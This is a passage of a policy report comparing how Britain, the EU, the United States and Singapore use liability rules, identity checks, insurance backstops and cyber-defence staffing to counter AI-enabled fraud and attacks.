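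AISI supplies much of the government's expertise, with more than 100 technical specialists. It mostly tests models rather than repairing the systems that attackers target, so its staff are not strictly defensive staff, but they can give defenders more warning if they see new models early. The UK's warning time therefore depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the most advanced models, and AISI had only recently regained access.

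AISI also has a resilience team that makes research grants through its Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* names four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. These are risks rather than defences, so a grant on fraud could lead to better authentication, a new liability rule or neither. But the team also wants to test which technical and policy measures work in practice, which is the evidence most needed to rank defences.

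The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has a larger programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes £59 million for the programme, which aims to use groups of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Researchers write down what a system must never do, and software then produces a mathematical proof that the system obeys this rule, which another program can check quickly. If the mathematical model matches the real system, such a proof would rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but it would not cover flaws that break no written rule.

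A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, is about how agents can deal securely with agents run by strangers. This is the closest the UK has come to funding authentication for agents. A 2025 law created a public register of certified digital identity services for people.

British law does little to make AI developers pay for harm. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods, but it doesn't clearly cover standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began a review of product liability in 2025. The UK's most important liability measure against AI-enabled crime may therefore be the bank refund rule, which regulators designed for ordinary fraud.

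### The European Union

The European Commission gave liability more attention than Britain did. In September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, it proposed an AI Liability Directive for victims who had to prove fault. The directive would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. Once a victim had shown that the provider broke a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that this caused the AI's harmful output, unless the provider proved otherwise.

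Before choosing this design, the Commission compared three options:

- make fault easier to prove
- do the same, and add strict liability with compulsory insurance for especially risky uses of AI
- make fault easier to prove now, and review the case for strict liability and insurance later

It assessed them for effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other laws, and proportionality, and chose the third. This is one of the few cases in which a government has published its criteria for choosing between versions of a defence. But the comparison covered only liability and insurance, so it could not show whether the same effort would have achieved more through authentication or staffing.

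In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the new product liability rules already covered much of what the directive would have covered. Those rules cover software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

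Under the new rules, a victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect if the maker still controlled the software. The maker stays liable even when a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the flaw, contributed to the damage. A victim can therefore claim without identifying the hacker, so the rules do well on attribution. But they don't cover many of the losses that AI-enabled attacks cause.

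| What happens | Can the victim claim under the new rules? |
|---|---|
| A defective AI medical device injures a patient | Yes |
| A hacker uses a software flaw to erase a family's photographs | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| A defective agent erases a company's order records | No, because the company used them for business |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to trick someone into sending money | No, because the loss is purely financial |

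The supplier that lost £200,000 of order records in the earlier example would get nothing under these rules. It would have to prove fault under national law, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier. The new rules also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

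The EU has been more ambitious with authentication. Each member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though residents don't have to use it. The wallet is usually a phone app that can prove the holder's identity or just one fact about them, such as that they are over 18. Banks and many other companies that must check customers' identities securely will have to accept the wallets by the end of 2027.

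Like other device-bound keys, the wallets resist agents at login but depend on safe enrolment and recovery. They identify people and organisations, not the agents acting for them. They have also been slow to introduce, as banks will not have to accept them until about 78 months after the Commission proposed them in June 2021. A similar project started nine months before a new capability arrived would leave society unprotected for about 69 months.

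The EU also pays for some defensive staff. In 2025 it gave its cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private specialists who can help member states after a large attack. That is €12 million a year, or about €444,000 for each of the 27 countries. A shared reserve makes sense if attacks strike different countries at different times, but if one flaw affects hospitals in all 27, the countries will compete for the same specialists.

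In November 2025 the EU's legislators provisionally agreed rules that would make banks refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank. Online platforms would have to repay the bank if they knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would give platforms part of the responsibility that British banks want them to have.

### The United States

American priorities are harder to determine because officials and members of both parties call for stronger cyber defence, but the government has cut the staff who provide it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reports that CISA had about 3,732 funded positions and that the Trump administration asked Congress to fund 2,649 in 2026, a reduction of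 29 per cent.

Many employees left before Congress decided. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reports that CISA had lost a third of its workforce through buyouts and early retirement by October 2025. That month, its parent department began laying off about 176 more people, many of them apparently at CISA. The administration then ended an incentive payment that covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). Critics had complained that the scheme also paid people without critical skills.

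In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that about 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant and that staff cuts had limited the agency's ability to support national security. But at a congressional hearing, Gottumukkala defended the cuts, saying "we have the staff that we need" (Utility Dive). Later reporting supports the memo, although a manager who wants to recruit has a reason to emphasise vacancies. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) found that CISA was still rebuilding in June 2026.

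Gottumukkala argued that CISA needed a more skilled workforce, not a larger one. This could be right if software handles enough of the cases. Suppose a security team can just keep up with its cases and then loses a third of its analysts. Software must settle a third of the cases to make up for the loss, or about 93 per cent if the number of cases also rises tenfold. Incentive payments for skilled people would be more useful in this smaller team than in a large one, because each analyst would handle harder cases.

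In a November 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Michael Rounds asked a federal task force to spread defensive AI tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wanted CISA to speed up adoption and NIST to set standards for the tools and for agents' permissions. They said the country had the expertise but lacked a coordinated national strategy. Their plan would have measurable milestones, including the time from discovery of a critical flaw to effective protection. This would be a good measure because a fix would count only once it protected somebody.

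The letter also reports that major American banks have found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes cannot tell whether the customer sent them. Blocking every agent would keep out those sent by thieves, but it would also annoy customers who rely on one. NIST's work on agent identity is meant to solve this authentication problem, but its standards are unfinished.

Authentication of people is more advanced, at least within government. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to adopt login methods that resist phishing, such as security keys. Many other organisations still lack basic protection. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026. The attacker was able to use stolen passwords to break into devices because their owners had chosen weak ones and had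 not turned on multi-factor authentication, an old defence that would have made the attack much harder.

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published enough information about models that professionals such as doctors use.

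Some US states have pursued their own AI liability rules. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though the victim must still prove the rest of the case. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed a rule closer to Weil's strict liability for developers. The future of such laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

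Federal documents also indicate priorities. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 enacted and proposed documents with the ratings of the 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. For each risk, it calculated a sector's gap as the experts' rating of the sector's vulnerability, rescaled to run from zero to one, minus the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. If experts rate health care 4 out of 5 (0.75 after rescaling) and 20 per cent of the documents mention it, the gap is 0.55.

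Hung and colleagues found that documents mention national security and public administration relatively often, but mention finance and health care less often than those sectors' vulnerability would suggest. The study leaves out general banking and health laws that don't mention AI, so this finding doesn't prove that the government neglects banks and hospitals. The study also measures attention to risks and sectors rather than support for particular defences, and a document about hospitals might recommend any of the four.

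Some priorities may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Geller (2026) reports in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* that experts expect closer scrutiny of CISA and a revival of cybersecurity grants for struggling local utilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats also want new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has. That complaint resembles Narayan's point about factory inspectors, and more staff would help address it.

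### Public backstops for insurers

A government can help insurers cope with correlated losses by promising to pay part of the largest ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, so Congress created a federal backstop. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. The scheme covers total losses of up to $100 billion a year.

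Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of premiums faces $700 million of claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million. The insurer still bears enough of the loss to have a reason to prevent it.

This backstop can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as an act of terrorism, which requires that the attackers tried to coerce the public or influence the government. Ransomware attacks carried out only for money would not qualify, and neither would damage that an AI agent caused by accident. Coverage therefore depends heavily on attribution, and the Treasury has never certified an attack. Since 2022 the Treasury has been studying whether the country needs a separate backstop for catastrophic cyber losses.

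Britain has a similar scheme, Pool Re, in which insurers share terrorism losses and the Treasury lends money if the pool runs out. Since 2018, it has covered physical damage that terrorists cause through a cyberattack, but it doesn't cover attacks that only lock up computers.

Without a formal backstop, a government may improvise one. In September 2025, after a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion bank loan to protect the company's suppliers. The guarantee may have saved many of them. But a guarantee arranged after an attack cannot require better security beforehand, and other large firms may now expect the same help. A formal scheme could charge premiums and set safety conditions, but, like private insurers, it would struggle to check what a policyholder's agents do.

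### Scam losses in Singapore

Singapore makes banks and telecoms companies share responsibility for phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake website or message to steal a customer's login details and take their money. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, banks must, for example, alert customers to outgoing payments immediately and wait 12 hours before allowing risky transactions from a newly activated device. Telecoms companies must filter text messages that contain known malicious links.

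Who pays depends on who failed in these duties:

| Bank met its duties? | Telecoms company met its duties? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The bank |
| No | No | The bank |
| Yes | No | The telecoms company |
| Yes | Yes | The customer |

The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money. Nobody has to identify the criminal. Unlike Britain's rule, the framework does not cover payments that a criminal persuades the customer to make, and it gives customers nothing if both companies followed the rules. Victims therefore get less protection, but companies know exactly what they must do to avoid paying.

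Exact duties also go out of date. If criminals move from text messages to calls by AI agents, a telecoms company could meet every duty while fraud rises. Singapore's regulators issued the framework as guidelines, so they can revise it faster than a statute. The framework may also need to cover other companies. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 lets the government impose duties on online platforms as well as banks and telecoms companies, though the duties apply to a sector only after a minister designates it.

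### Advice from companies and scientists

Companies have mostly advised governments to put defensive staffing and tools first. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed making AI-powered defence more widely available. In August, more than 100 organisations, including AI developers, banks and the insurer Zurich, signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asking governments and others to give defenders tools, funding and support.

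OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a more detailed blueprint published in October, argues that defenders have a brief advantage before advanced hacking abilities become widely available (the warning time described earlier). It urges governments to use this period to give defenders access to AI and to fix old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It would also require AI developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control.

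Duties on all four groups make sense, because a developer can't stop a hospital from giving an agent too many permissions. But the victim of an accident would still need to know who has to pay. If an agent erased a supplier's records and the duties led only to inspections and fines, a regulator could punish the right company and the supplier would still bear the loss. OpenAI also stands to gain from public spending on AI tools.

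Legislators also struggle to act as quickly as the blueprint urges. By October 2026, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been before Parliament for 11 months, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. Bills introduced now will probably come too late for the next models and protect only against later ones. Governments can spend money faster than they can pass laws, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* advises Congress to do both, by requiring or rewarding checks of government and civilian networks and by funding especially vulnerable sectors. Leiserson's testimony to Congress in December, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), also called for stronger public institutions.

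Scientists have given governments broader advice in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It makes societal resilience a separate fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention is not enough. It recommends work on incident reporting, faster patching and ways to identify agents. It also suggests that rival countries could share reports of AI incidents, as competing aircraft makers share accident data.

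The Consensus does not rank the four defences. It is a research agenda, not a policy document, and its contributors disagree about which research should come first. Its five goals for incident response and resilience include neither liability nor insurance, perhaps because these are mostly questions for lawyers and economists. But it warns that market incentives alone failed to prevent some accidents that developers already knew how to avoid. Liability is one way to change those incentives.

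Its companion report on agents finds that governments increasingly treat agent identity as a basic requirement in their guidance. Singapore advises organisations to track each agent and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator wants a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent can look up its developer, declared abilities and safety certification. A Chinese standards committee is also writing rules for agent identifiers. A central register would be convenient for banks, but an attacker who altered it could make a malicious agent look trustworthy to everyone who checks it.

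### Stated criteria and the state of the law

The EU's comparison of liability options had the most explicit criteria, though the Commission later withdrew the resulting proposal for lack of political agreement. AISI stated its criteria for choosing risks, but these don't cover the choice between defences. The British government has also published five AI scenarios that could help with that choice. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports that the Government Office for Science developed them to help officials make policies more robust. Officials could estimate how well each defence would do in all five scenarios, and then calculate its largest regret, which is the most it would fall short of the best defence in any one scenario.

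Narayan's example of factory inspectors supports building expert institutions, but it doesn't give officials a test they could apply to insurance or authentication. Gottumukkala mentioned controlling costs and maximising return when discussing CISA's staff, but gave no figure for the harm that a smaller workforce would fail to prevent. Cantwell and Rounds asked for measurable milestones, which would help to judge a programme after the government had chosen it.

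The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Proposed" includes standards and agreements that are not yet final.

| Defence | United Kingdom | European Union | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of people | In force: register of identity services | In force: wallets due by end of 2026 | In force for federal agencies | In force: national digital identity |
| Authentication of agents | Absent, but research under way | Absent | Proposed: standards in development | In force: voluntary guidance |
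| Liability for scams | In force: banks | Proposed: banks and platforms | Absent for payments that victims make themselves | In force: banks and telecoms companies, for phishing |
| Liability for defective software and AI | Absent for AI; product law under review | In force from 9 December 2026; AI Liability Directive withdrawn | Proposed federally; partly in force in California | Absent |
| Public insurance backstop | In force for terrorism only | Absent | In force for terrorism only | Absent |
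| Defensive staffing | In force; team for agent incidents proposed | In force: shared reserve | In force, with far fewer staff | In force: national cyber agency |
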